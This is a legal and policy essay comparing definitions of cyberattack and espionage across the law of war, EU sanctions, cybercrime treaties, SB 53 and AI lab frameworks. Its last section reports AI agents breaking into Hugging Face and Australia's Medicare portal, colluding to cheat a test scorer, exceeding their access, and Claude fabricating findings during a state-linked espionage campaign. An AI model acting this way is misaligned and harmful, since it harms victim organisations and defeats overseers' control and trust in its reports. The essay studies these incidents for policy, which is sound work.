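Israel counts a cyber operation as an attack only if it is expected to cause death, injury or physical damage. It argues that physical damage has been part of the legal meaning of "attack" since the term first appeared, and that this is why nobody has treated electronic jamming, economic sanctions or the seizure of property as attacks. In Israel's view, shutting down a military airfield's electricity would not be an attack by itself, but it might be if the intruder expected an aircraft to crash as a result. Denmark also requires physical damage or injury. The Tallinn Manual reflects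 a slightly wider version of this view, in which a loss of function counts if someone has to replace physical parts.

The ICRC, by contrast, considers an operation designed to disable a computer or network an attack, whether the attacker uses a bomb or malware. Zhou (2026), an ICRC legal adviser, argues in the post *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* that a very narrow reading of "attack" may be hard to reconcile with the purpose of the law, because civilians depend on hospital networks and power grids that an intruder can disable without damaging them. Ireland similarly argues that if disabling a system were not an attack, essential rules protecting civilians might not cover an operation that shut down a bank or a telephone network.

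The text of the Protocol gives this position some support. Article 52 defines military objectives as objects whose "destruction, capture or neutralization" would bring a definite military advantage. Neutralising something can mean putting it out of action without destroying it, so the drafters seem to have considered more than physical destruction. The argument is not conclusive, because Article 52 describes lawful targets, while Article 49 still requires an attack to be an act of violence.

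States that include loss of function do not agree on how much is enough:

- France counts a temporary failure if the other side has to act to restore the system, for example by repairing equipment or reinstalling a network. It does not count a denial-of-service operation against a propaganda website, which it compares to jamming a radio broadcast.
- Costa Rica counts any disabling of the targeted system, even if it is temporary and reversible, and specifically includes encryption by ransomware.
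- Italy counts disruption in the functioning of critical infrastructure if it is more than minimal.
- New Zealand counts loss of function "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack", meaning an attack with physical weapons. CCDCOE places New Zealand among the states with a wide definition, but Biggio and Kastelic think it means permanent and irreversible loss and put it on the narrow side.

Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that had mentioned "attack" in their national positions. They classified 12 as expansive, meaning that physical damage is not required, and six as restrictive. The other six had taken no clear side. The expansive view is therefore more common among states that have addressed the question, but most have not, and classifying those that have requires some judgment, as New Zealand's case shows. The United States is hard to classify because in 2016 it listed factors to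 consider, including whether the effects are kinetic, without saying which were decisive.

Recent diplomacy has not settled the question. After September 2024, a group of states and the ICRC began consultations on cyber operations in armed conflict as part of a wider initiative on the law of war, and they published a first draft text on 1 April 2026. Zhou, writing that month, still treated disabling without physical damage as an open question. In July the ICRC asked states to discuss in more depth the limits on operations with non-physical effects. It announced the initiative's practical guidance on 3 November in *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026). A high-level conference is due to follow in Jordan on 7 December, according to the ICRC's *Joint statement on the Global Initiative to galvanize political commitment* (2026). Such guidance can help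 states converge on an interpretation, but it does not amend Article 49.

### Whether deleting data damages an object

The second dispute is whether data is an "object". If it is, deleting a database destroys an object and is therefore an attack, even if every machine keeps running. Otherwise, the deletion is an attack only when it has some further effect, such as harm to a patient.

Those who say that data is not an object rely on the ordinary meaning of the word. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol described an object as something visible and tangible, and data is neither. Israel and Denmark take this position, but they accept that an operation against data may be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical things.

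The ICRC now argues that essential civilian data needs the same protection as civilian objects. Its examples include medical records, tax records, bank accounts and election lists. A government that once kept these on paper now keeps them on servers, and it would be odd if burning the paper were an attack but wiping the server was not. The ICRC acknowledges that the question is unresolved.

Even fewer states have taken a position on whether data is an object. Biggio and Kastelic found 11. Seven of them, including France, Germany, Austria, Colombia and Costa Rica, regard data as an object, two do not, and two want further study.

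Neither dispute would bring ordinary espionage into the definition. Copying a database does not damage it, even if the database counts as an object, and reading the files on a server does not impair its function. The closest to an exception is when spies install malware or delete activity logs to hide their presence, as they often do. A strict reader who regarded all data as an object could call the deletion damage. Most lawyers would probably consider it too slight to matter, since Israel and Canada both say that harm must be more than minimal. Germany excludes "mere" intrusion and copying, which leaves a little room for the strict reading.

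### One hospital network, three acts

Suppose members of State B's armed forces break into the network of a large public hospital in State A. They could copy the patient records, encrypt them so doctors cannot read them, or switch off the ventilators in intensive care. The first steps might be identical in all three cases. For the last column of the table, assume that the two states are already at war and that the operation is part of the conflict.

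| What the intruder does | Use of force (Article 2(4)) | Armed attack (Article 51) | Attack in the law-of-war sense (Article 49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | No | No | No, except perhaps on Pakistan's wording |
| Encrypts the records | Unlikely; **disputed** if the disruption is severe | Very unlikely | **Disputed**, unless harm to patients is foreseeable |
| Stops the ventilators | Yes, if patients die or are seriously injured | Probably; **disputed** if few people are harmed | Yes |

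Copying the records meets none of the tests, but it may still be unlawful in wartime. Parties to a conflict must "respect and protect" medical units, which rules out interfering with their work as well as attacking them. In CCDCOE's analysis, this duty forbids deleting, altering or otherwise negatively affecting medical data. It is less clear whether quiet copying counts as negatively affecting the data, because the hospital can go on treating patients as before.

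Experts disagree about whether encrypting data counts as an attack. In *Scenario 20*, ransomware locks the computers at 30% of State A's hospitals, all of them public. Doctors cannot see test results, and the hospitals send urgent cases elsewhere. Specialists find the decryption key after three days. By then, two patients have died on the way to private hospitals, though investigators cannot establish whether prompt admission would have saved them.

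CCDCOE considers it unlikely that this operation was a use of force. It caused no direct physical damage, any link to the deaths was indirect, and two deaths might be too few even if State A could prove the link. But CCDCOE concludes that the same operation would be an attack under the law of war if it took place during an armed conflict. A state that counts loss of function as damage would reach this conclusion because the computers stopped working. A state that requires injury or physical damage could also reach it, because anyone who disrupts 30% of a country's hospitals can expect patients to suffer. If the intruder had encrypted only a clinic's billing records, only the first argument would be available, and whether the operation was an attack would depend on whether loss of function counts as damage.

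Stopping the ventilators is the easiest case under Article 49 because patients will foreseeably die, and even Israel and Denmark would call that an attack. It is less certain whether State A could respond in self-defence. Under the International Court of Justice's approach, State A would have to show that the harm was grave enough to be an armed attack, and there is no agreed number of deaths that meets that standard. In the United States' view, any unlawful use of force would be enough.

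If the two states were at peace, Article 49 would not apply to any of these acts unless the operation itself began an armed conflict. Switching off the ventilators might begin one. CCDCOE finds it unclear whether states would accept that encryption had done so. State A would still have claims under peacetime law. Chatham House recounts that a British Attorney General gave the targeting of essential medical services as an example of prohibited intervention.

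### What a borrowed definition would leave out

A red line that used "attack" in the law-of-war sense would not cover copying a ministry's email or a hospital's records, and at most one state's wording suggests otherwise. It would not cover vulnerability discovery on any reading. It would cover ransomware that disabled a system if the parties counted causing a loss of functionality as an attack. Otherwise, it would cover ransomware only if injury or physical damage was foreseeable. Even the wider reading would not cover a thief who only threatened to publish stolen files.

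These are the gaps if the drafters borrowed only the type of harm. If they also borrowed the requirement of an armed conflict, the red line would not apply in peacetime, and an AI system that switched off ventilators in a country at peace would not cross it.

One objection is that a peacetime agreement on AI need not use wartime vocabulary. The parties can define "cyberattack" however they like. Even if they leave it undefined, the usual rules of treaty interpretation give the word its ordinary meaning in context, unless the parties intended a special technical one. The existing proposals also suggest that their drafters meant something wider. The 2024 Beijing statement refers to cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses", a harm that Article 49 does not cover.

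States have already agreed on peacetime norms that don't use the word "attack". One of the UN expert group's 2015 norms is that states should not conduct or support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its operation in providing services to the public. This norm is voluntary, but it covers encrypting a hospital's computers, whether or not a locked computer counts as a damaged object.

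The objection therefore holds for ransomware. It is much weaker for espionage, because peacetime definitions often exclude espionage too. Sander (2019), in *The Sound of Silence*, defines a peacetime cyber attack as a state operation that alters, disrupts, degrades or destroys computer systems or the information in them. He puts cyber espionage in a separate category because it acquires information without destroying anything. On his definition, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware, which encrypted data on hundreds of thousands of computers worldwide, was a cyber attack, but copying the ministry's email was not.

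Sander also observes that when the United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry, neither said which rule of international law North Korea had broken. Governments can evidently call something an attack in public without committing themselves to a legal meaning. That would be harder in a binding agreement, and a government that wanted its AI systems to keep spying would have a reason to argue for the narrowest available meaning of "cyberattack". If the agreement left the term undefined, that government could make a credible argument from Article 49, even though the agreement had nothing to do with war, because treaty interpreters may take other relevant rules of international law into account.

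## Do other laws and company safety rules count data theft as a cyberattack?

Only some of them count data theft as a cyberattack. European Union sanctions law counts breaking into a computer, or stealing data from it, as a cyber-attack. The US intelligence community has put the same acts in a separate category, cyber espionage. Cybercrime treaties make unauthorised entry a crime but don't call it a cyberattack. None of these texts treats finding a flaw on one's own computer as an attack, but some AI safety rules treat the ability to find flaws automatically as a reason for safeguards.

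This section compares eight texts. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2019/797* (2019) lets the EU sanction people responsible for cyber-attacks. James Clapper, then US Director of National Intelligence, gave the Senate two definitions in March 2013. The Budapest Convention of 2001 and the UN Convention against Cybercrime of 2024 are criminal law treaties. The other four concern AI developers: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53; the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task; and the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

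| Text | What it is for | Does copying data count? | Does finding flaws count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU sanctions decision | Travel bans and frozen assets | **Yes** | No, but helping an attacker prepare can |
| US definitions of 2013 | Describing threats to Congress | No, it is espionage | No |
| Budapest Convention | Punishing individuals | Usually, through the break-in or interception | No, but making tools for a crime can |
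| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Punishing individuals | Usually, as above | No, as above |
| SB 53 | Making developers plan for and report catastrophes | Unclear, and the harm must be very large | Not by itself |
| EU code of practice | Making developers assess and reduce risks | Not named separately | **Yes**, as an ability |
| OpenAI's "Critical" level | Triggering safeguards | Not named separately | **Yes**, if the model also writes working exploits |
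| Google DeepMind's cyber level | Triggering safeguards | Not named separately | Only as help with high-impact attacks |

### European sanctions on spying

Article 1 of the EU decision defines a cyber-attack as an action involving access to an information system, interference with the system, interference with data, or interception of data, if the owner has not authorised it or the law does not permit it. Any one of the four is enough, so an intruder who only enters a server and leaves has carried out a cyber-attack. The short definition on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, mentions "access to and interference with information systems", but the decision itself lists them as alternatives. Article 2 counts "theft of data" as interference with data, even though the victim normally still has its copy.

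Copying a European foreign ministry's email would easily meet this definition. Under the decision, cyber-attacks that threaten a member state include attacks on systems used for external relations, such as those of diplomatic missions, and on systems that hold classified information.

Under the decision, sanctions require a cyber-attack with a "significant effect", or a potentially significant effect if the attack was only attempted. The factors that can make an effect significant include disruption, economic loss, the benefit to the perpetrator, and "the amount or nature of data stolen". A theft can therefore meet the threshold even if it doesn't disrupt any systems.

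The Council has used the decision in this way. On 30 July 2020 it put six people and three organisations on the sanctions list, and all six people were there for intrusions or attempted intrusions:

- Two Chinese men were listed for Operation Cloud Hopper, as was a company in Tianjin. The operation targeted multinational companies on six continents and gained access to commercially sensitive data. The Council's reasons mention significant economic loss but no deleted files or disabled systems.
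- Four Russian military intelligence officers had tried to get into the Wi-Fi network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague in April 2018. Dutch military intelligence stopped them. The Council called this an attempted cyber-attack because success would have compromised the network's security and the organisation's investigations.

The Council put the two other organisations on the list for operations that included the WannaCry and NotPetya malware and the attacks on Ukraine's power grid. It called all of these operations cyberattacks, whether they stole data or cut off electricity.

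This definition is compatible with the views of Germany and the Netherlands, two EU members that think an intrusion violates sovereignty only if it causes some harm. A state may refuse someone entry without showing that anyone broke international law, and sanctioning someone is not a judgment on what states may do. The definition also poses little risk to EU governments, because the decision targets threats from outside the Union and the Council can add a name only by unanimous vote, so any member could keep its own intelligence officers off the list.

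Vulnerability discovery is not among the four actions. The decision does cover people who give technical support to a cyber-attack or help prepare one. The Council listed Zhang Shilong, one of the Cloud Hopper men, partly for malware that he developed and tested. Someone who found zero-days for a group that carries out such attacks could probably be listed too, but only because of the connection to an attack or attempted attack. A security company that looks for flaws to report them has no such connection.

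### The American distinction between attack and espionage

Clapper's annual threat assessment for 2013 divided cyber threats into cyber attacks and cyber espionage. As quoted by Lawfare, it defined a cyber attack as an offensive operation "intended to create physical effects or to manipulate, disrupt, or delete data", and cyber espionage as "intrusions into networks to access sensitive diplomatic, military, or economic information". Stealing the ministry's email is clearly espionage under these definitions.

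Clapper's definition of an attack is still fairly wide. His examples range from a denial-of-service operation that temporarily blocks a website to physical damage to a power turbine. Blocking the website would not meet Rule 92 of the Tallinn Manual, which requires injury or damage. Copying data falls outside Clapper's definition of an attack because it leaves the data unchanged. Finding a flaw falls outside both of his definitions because it involves no operation against anyone.

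Officials could call something espionage and still consider it harmful. In *Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States* (2013), the record of a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing, the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, raised the theft of American companies' intellectual property alongside denial-of-service attacks on American banks.

As an intelligence chief, Clapper may also have had a reason to separate espionage from attack. He warned the senators that budget cuts would hurt his agencies' cyber work, in which they needed to "maintain and increase access to adversaries" and give warning of a cyber attack on the United States. If that access included access to computer networks, as the context implies, his agencies were doing what his own definitions call espionage, and he probably would not have wanted to call it attack. This is an inference, and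 the distinction also has a more ordinary use, because a bank whose website is down needs different help from a manufacturer whose designs are leaking. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Joint Statement for the Record* (2017) still listed espionage and attack separately.

The distinction's weak point is that it depends on the intruder's intent, and victims have trouble telling espionage from pre-positioning. Under Clapper's wording, the same quiet intrusion could fall into either category.

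### What the cybercrime treaties punish

Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* describes the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention as the most comprehensive and widely accepted binding instrument on cybercrime. Article 2 requires parties to criminalize intentionally entering a computer system "without right". Article 3 covers the interception of non-public transmissions, Article 4 covers damaging, deleting or altering data, and Article 5 covers seriously hindering a system's operation.

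Copying data is not a separate offence on this list, but someone who steals data has usually committed a listed offence to get it. Someone who breaks into the ministry's server commits the Article 2 offence before reading any messages, and someone who taps the line commits the Article 3 offence. The main gap is the employee who copies files he is allowed to open, since he may have committed neither offence.

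Article 6 covers making, selling, obtaining or distributing a program designed mainly for committing one of these crimes, if the person intends it for that use. It exempts work such as the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. It does not list finding a flaw, but it could cover an exploit written for an intruder. Criminal liability can therefore begin at the second stage of the six-stage table, before anyone has entered the target's system. Liability at that stage depends on purpose, which can't be determined just by observing an AI agent test software on its operator's own machine.

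The UN Convention against Cybercrime follows the same pattern in Articles 7 to 11. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, the General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024, and states can sign it until 31 December 2026. It enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. In late November 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* listed 96 signatories, including the EU, but only three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Britain had signed, but the United States had not.

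A party can narrow these offences when it joins. Azerbaijan, for example, punishes unauthorised access only if the intruder gets past security measures to obtain data or with some other dishonest or criminal intent, and it punishes data interference only if it causes serious harm. An intruder who copies the ministry's email is therefore a criminal in Azerbaijan, while one who deletes a few unimportant files might not be guilty of data interference. This is nearly the reverse of Clapper's scheme, in which deleting data makes an operation an attack and copying it does not.

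Signing these treaties does not commit a state to stop spying. The treaties require governments to prosecute individuals, and a government does not normally prosecute its own intelligence officers for doing their jobs. According to the official explanatory report to the Budapest Convention, the words "without right" leave room for what officials do under lawful government authority, including to protect national security.

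Governments are already discussing additions to the UN treaty. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to criminalise the intentional spread of false information using AI, and a broader Russian draft that includes the criminal use of AI. As described there, neither proposal deals specifically with AI systems that break into networks. Malwarebytes' *Around 70 countries sign new UN Cybercrime Convention* reported that some security experts fear the treaty already goes too far and could make legitimate research a crime.

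### California's undefined word

California's SB 53 is the text closest in subject to an AI red line, because it deals with cyberattacks that an AI model carries out largely by itself. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to developers of "frontier" models, defined as general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

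The word "cyberattack" appears in the definition of a catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident of a listed kind. One listed kind is conduct by the model "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

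The statute defines "property", "deploy" and "model weight", but not "cyberattack". Its text gives some support both to counting data theft as a cyberattack and to excluding it. The legislators' opening findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a danger, and hacking normally includes breaking in to steal data. But when the legislators wanted to cover the theft of a developer's own model, they wrote "unauthorized access" and "exfiltration", so they could have used the same words for cyberattacks.

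Whether data theft counts as a cyberattack may not matter much when the data is valuable, because the statute also lists theft. Its definition of property includes intangible property, and taking a trade secret can be theft under California's penal code. An AI agent that stole chip designs worth several billion dollars might therefore qualify even if copying is not a cyberattack. The developer could reply that the owner still has the designs and has not "lost" them, although they may be worth much less once a competitor has them.

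The theft of the ministry's email almost certainly falls outside the statute. It would not directly injure 50 people, and the loss would be hard to count as $1 billion of property. An intelligence officer who follows the agent's progress and can stop it also provides some supervision. If the intelligence service were American, the statute's exception for lawful activity of the federal government would probably apply.

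SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, but does not prohibit cyberattacks or the models that could carry them out. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. The law therefore lets each of these companies decide whether the ability to find vulnerabilities is a dangerous capability, and makes the company's answer partly enforceable.

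### Thresholds for AI models

The EU's code of practice explicitly covers vulnerability discovery. The code is voluntary, and developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess the risk of "cyber offence", meaning that a model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks. The code's examples of how this could happen include "automated vulnerability discovery" and writing exploits. It does not mention data theft separately, whereas the EU's sanctions decision covers data theft but not finding flaws.

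The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two cyber levels, "High" and "Critical". A model is Critical if it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

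To meet the first of these tests, a model must be able to exploit the flaws it finds, but it need not attack anyone. It could meet the test by working only on its operator's own computer. The second test does not distinguish attacks that steal from attacks that destroy, so a model that could plan and carry out the theft of a well-defended ministry's email would seem to qualify.

In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as the first model to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. The label alone does not show which of the two abilities a model has. The framework does not ban Critical models, but it requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers within days, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would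 get its full cyber capabilities.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. A model reaches the cyber threshold when it gives attackers enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Finding vulnerabilities counts only to the extent that it contributes to that harm. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could therefore classify equally capable models differently, because OpenAI considers what a model can do and Google DeepMind also considers how much harm would probably follow.

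### Why the definitions differ

How broad each definition is depends largely on what happens to someone who falls within it, and on who decides. The EU can call every unauthorised entry a cyber-attack because ministers choose afterwards whom to punish. Prosecutors have similar discretion, and criminal law can also use intent to distinguish criminals from people who do similar things for legitimate reasons. A company has to apply its threshold before anything has happened, when there is no victim or motive to examine, so it can only measure what the model is able to do. If it sets the threshold too low, it spends money on security it did not need.

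A red line is supposed to hold in all circumstances, so it has no such exceptions. If its drafters copied the EU's four actions, they would forbid all AI-assisted spying, including by European governments. If they copied the treaties' phrase "without right", each government could authorise its own agents and claim that the ban did not apply to them. SB 53's wording would not settle the dispute about espionage, and its threshold of $1 billion or 50 casualties would exclude most real operations.

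A prohibition that used OpenAI's definition of its Critical level would outlaw GPT-6 Astra, even for a security company that used the model only to find and repair flaws in its own software. As a trigger for safeguards, the definition allows a developer to keep a powerful model and give defenders access to it.

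## What have AI systems done inside other organisations' networks, and was it espionage?

Only one of the well-documented cases was espionage in the usual sense. In 2025, a group that the AI company Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used one of Anthropic's models to break into companies and government agencies and copy their data. In the 2026 cases, AI companies were testing their own models when the models got into other organisations' systems without being asked to. The models often took information, but no state was behind them, so ordinary computer-crime law applies. That law usually requires that a person intended the intrusion.

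### GTG-1002, a campaign that people directed

The main public record of the first case is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Anthropic's model, Claude, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It did not name the victims but said they included major technology companies and government agencies.

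Claude collected user credentials, system configurations and sensitive operational data, then sorted them by intelligence value. At one technology company it also looked for proprietary information. Anthropic mentions no deleted files or disabled systems. In one of its examples, however, Claude left a hidden account through which the group could return, and the group seems to have passed lasting access to other teams afterwards. That access could have served for pre-positioning as well as spying.

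Anthropic claims that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to spread through a system, and the final choice of what to take. The campaign was largely autonomous because nobody approved each command, but people did approve each kind of act that the victims would complain about.

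The percentage is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not explain exactly what it counted. It inferred the figure from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second. In one of the two examples it gives, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples was about 1 to 14 percent, whereas Anthropic puts the human share of total effort across the whole campaign at 10 to 20 percent. Counting important decisions instead would give people a much larger share. Speed is also imperfect evidence of what the AI contributed, because the group mostly used standard security programs, which could send requests faster than a person long before anyone connected them to a language model.

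Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up, claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic described in 2025 as an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. Claude's unreliable reports are also a good reason to count only the intrusions that Anthropic confirmed.

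Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic's report contains no technical traces that other defenders could compare with their own records, and it gives no evidence for the link to China. The company could see only what happened on its own service. It also had some commercial interest in the story, since the report recommends Claude for defence, although disclosing that spies used Claude may not help sell it. The outline seems credible, but the figure of 80 to 90 percent is Anthropic's own estimate, and the report does not define what it measures.

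Anthropic's executive summary calls the campaign both "cyber espionage" and a "cyberattack".

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. The system accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It did not yet know whose system it was, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

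Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents were its own. They had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which a model must break into software and retrieve an answer. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, and had not given them direct access to the internet. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the solutions.

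OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data, and gained credentials to the company's messaging platform. Some of them copied private test data into a public dataset on the same site, which a spy would normally avoid. They also got into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. In July, OpenAI had reported that the models used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. They only read what was in two of those accounts.

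Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace its credentials, though neither company reported that the agents had destroyed anything there. The clearest disruption was at OpenAI, where heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal service on 4 July.

OpenAI described the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed", but its staff had told the models to hack, and the models hacked the wrong target. This matters for the question of fault because the Hugging Face intrusion was much closer to what OpenAI had asked for than the Medicare intrusion was.

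Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 agent transcripts to try to find out why the agents attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials that the group could share.

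The agents were therefore gathering information, but for a purpose of no interest to an intelligence service. According to OpenAI, most of them already had the right answer and kept going in case the scorer checked how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI asked two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the extent of the security compromise, so the evidence on what the agents entered and took comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face. This evidence is still better than that for GTG-1002, because Hugging Face published its first account before it knew that OpenAI was responsible, and the two companies' descriptions broadly agree.

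### The Australian Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal gives researchers access to aggregate figures. The agent had been assigned to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test, and nobody had asked it to hack anything. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the portal refused the agent certain information and that the agent then chose to "scale the fence", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

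On 23 November, the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes from OpenAI's notice to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept its access. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the information also included non-public statistics, but only in aggregate form.

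Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability and rated the impact as low. It took the portal offline as a precaution on 15 September. The only disruption came from the victim's response, as in Austria's example of the foreign ministry.

Accounts of what happened on other Australian websites do not quite match. In September, Marles said that contact with three other sites appeared "entirely normal" and had involved only public information. One of those sites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but according to Information Age's later timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from that institute before it turned to Medicare. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it not public, in at least five federal and state government websites.

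Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggested that the Medicare hack could be the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website. If Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 is right, an AI agent working for spies had already broken into government agencies in 2025, though the Medicare hack could still be the first that no person ordered.

The Australian government learned of the intrusion only because OpenAI reported it. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not send an email until 10 September, and then to a mailbox for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days later. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might not have come to light without the company's email, and called the intrusion "not super-sophisticated". A quiet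 intrusion by an AI agent can evidently go unnoticed for months even when the agent isn't working for anyone who wants to hide it, so the number of known cases may be a poor guide to the total.

### Cases at Anthropic and Google

Misaligned Anthropic agents have also hacked other organisations' websites, according to Information Age's report on the October hearing in Australia. Anthropic told the hearing it was not aware of any incidents involving Australian government websites.

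Google seems to have had a case too, though the evidence is weak. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian local news report, mentions that Google's Gemini model autonomously entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. It calls this the first known case of an AI leaving a controlled test and entering real systems.

OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of cybersecurity incidents involving unintended actions by its agents. Some of these may not have been break-ins. But models from several leading AI companies have now entered real systems by mistake, so it is hard to treat the Hugging Face intrusion as a one-off.

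### Who has to be behind an intrusion for it to be espionage?

In cyber espionage, a state or someone acting for it secretly obtains confidential information through computer networks. The table compares the three best-documented cases with each part of this definition.

| Case | Confidential information taken | Secrecy | By or for a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Credentials, operational and proprietary data | Yes, including a hidden account for later use | **Yes**, according to Anthropic |
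| Hugging Face | Private datasets and credentials | Mixed | No |
| Medicare portal | Internal files and aggregate statistics | Unnoticed, but no reported attempt to hide | No |

The evidence of secrecy at Hugging Face is mixed. Hugging Face had to separate the intruder's real effects from decoy activity, but METR and Redwood found that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people, and that most of the concealment they saw was aimed at the automatic scorer. The last column is much clearer, and it is enough to exclude both of the OpenAI cases.

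The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out when an act is attributed to a state. A state is responsible for what its organs do, including its armed forces, police and intelligence services, even when they exceed their orders. It is also responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for private acts that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

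The test of control is strict. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice accepted that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but did not hold it responsible for their violations of the law of war. That would have required effective control over the operations in which the violations took place. The court confirmed this test in 2007, when it ruled on whether Serbia was responsible for the Srebrenica massacre.

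Anthropic calls GTG-1002 "state-sponsored", which is not a legal category. If the group is a unit of a Chinese ministry, or a contractor that carried out this campaign on instructions, China is responsible for everything it did. But if it is a private gang that receives some official money and sells what it finds, the campaign may not be attributable to China. Anthropic's report does not give enough information to tell which of these is true.

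Claude's share of the work does not change this. The articles refer to persons and groups of persons, which here means the people who chose the targets and approved the intrusions. A state cannot escape responsibility by having its officers use a program that does more of the work.

If China ran the campaign, international law, as usually interpreted, is fairly lenient towards it, except for the taking of any embassy correspondence on the government agencies' servers. Stealing proprietary data from a technology company might also have broken China's 2015 pledge on commercial spying, but Anthropic does not say what the group wanted the data for.

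OpenAI is a private company, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the US government told it to enter Hugging Face or Medicare. Regulating a company or buying its products does not amount to directing its test agents. The intrusions were not acts of the United States, so they were not state espionage.

Australia could instead try to argue that the United States knowingly allowed others to use its territory for acts that violated Australia's rights, which the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949 prohibits. States disagree about how far this prohibition applies to computer networks. There is also no sign that the US government knew about the Medicare intrusion while it was happening. A government would find it harder to plead ignorance now that companies have reported so many incidents, but knowing that such accidents happen is still different from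 knowing about a particular one.

International law's tolerance of spying does not help OpenAI either, because it applies to states' dealings with each other and not to a company that enters a foreign computer. State spies also break the target country's criminal law, but their own government will usually protect them. A company's employees have no such protection if the victims and the prosecutors are in the same country as the company.

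Although GTG-1002 was deliberate and covert, it may have been lawful between states. That defence isn't available for the Medicare intrusion, even though it was accidental and minor.

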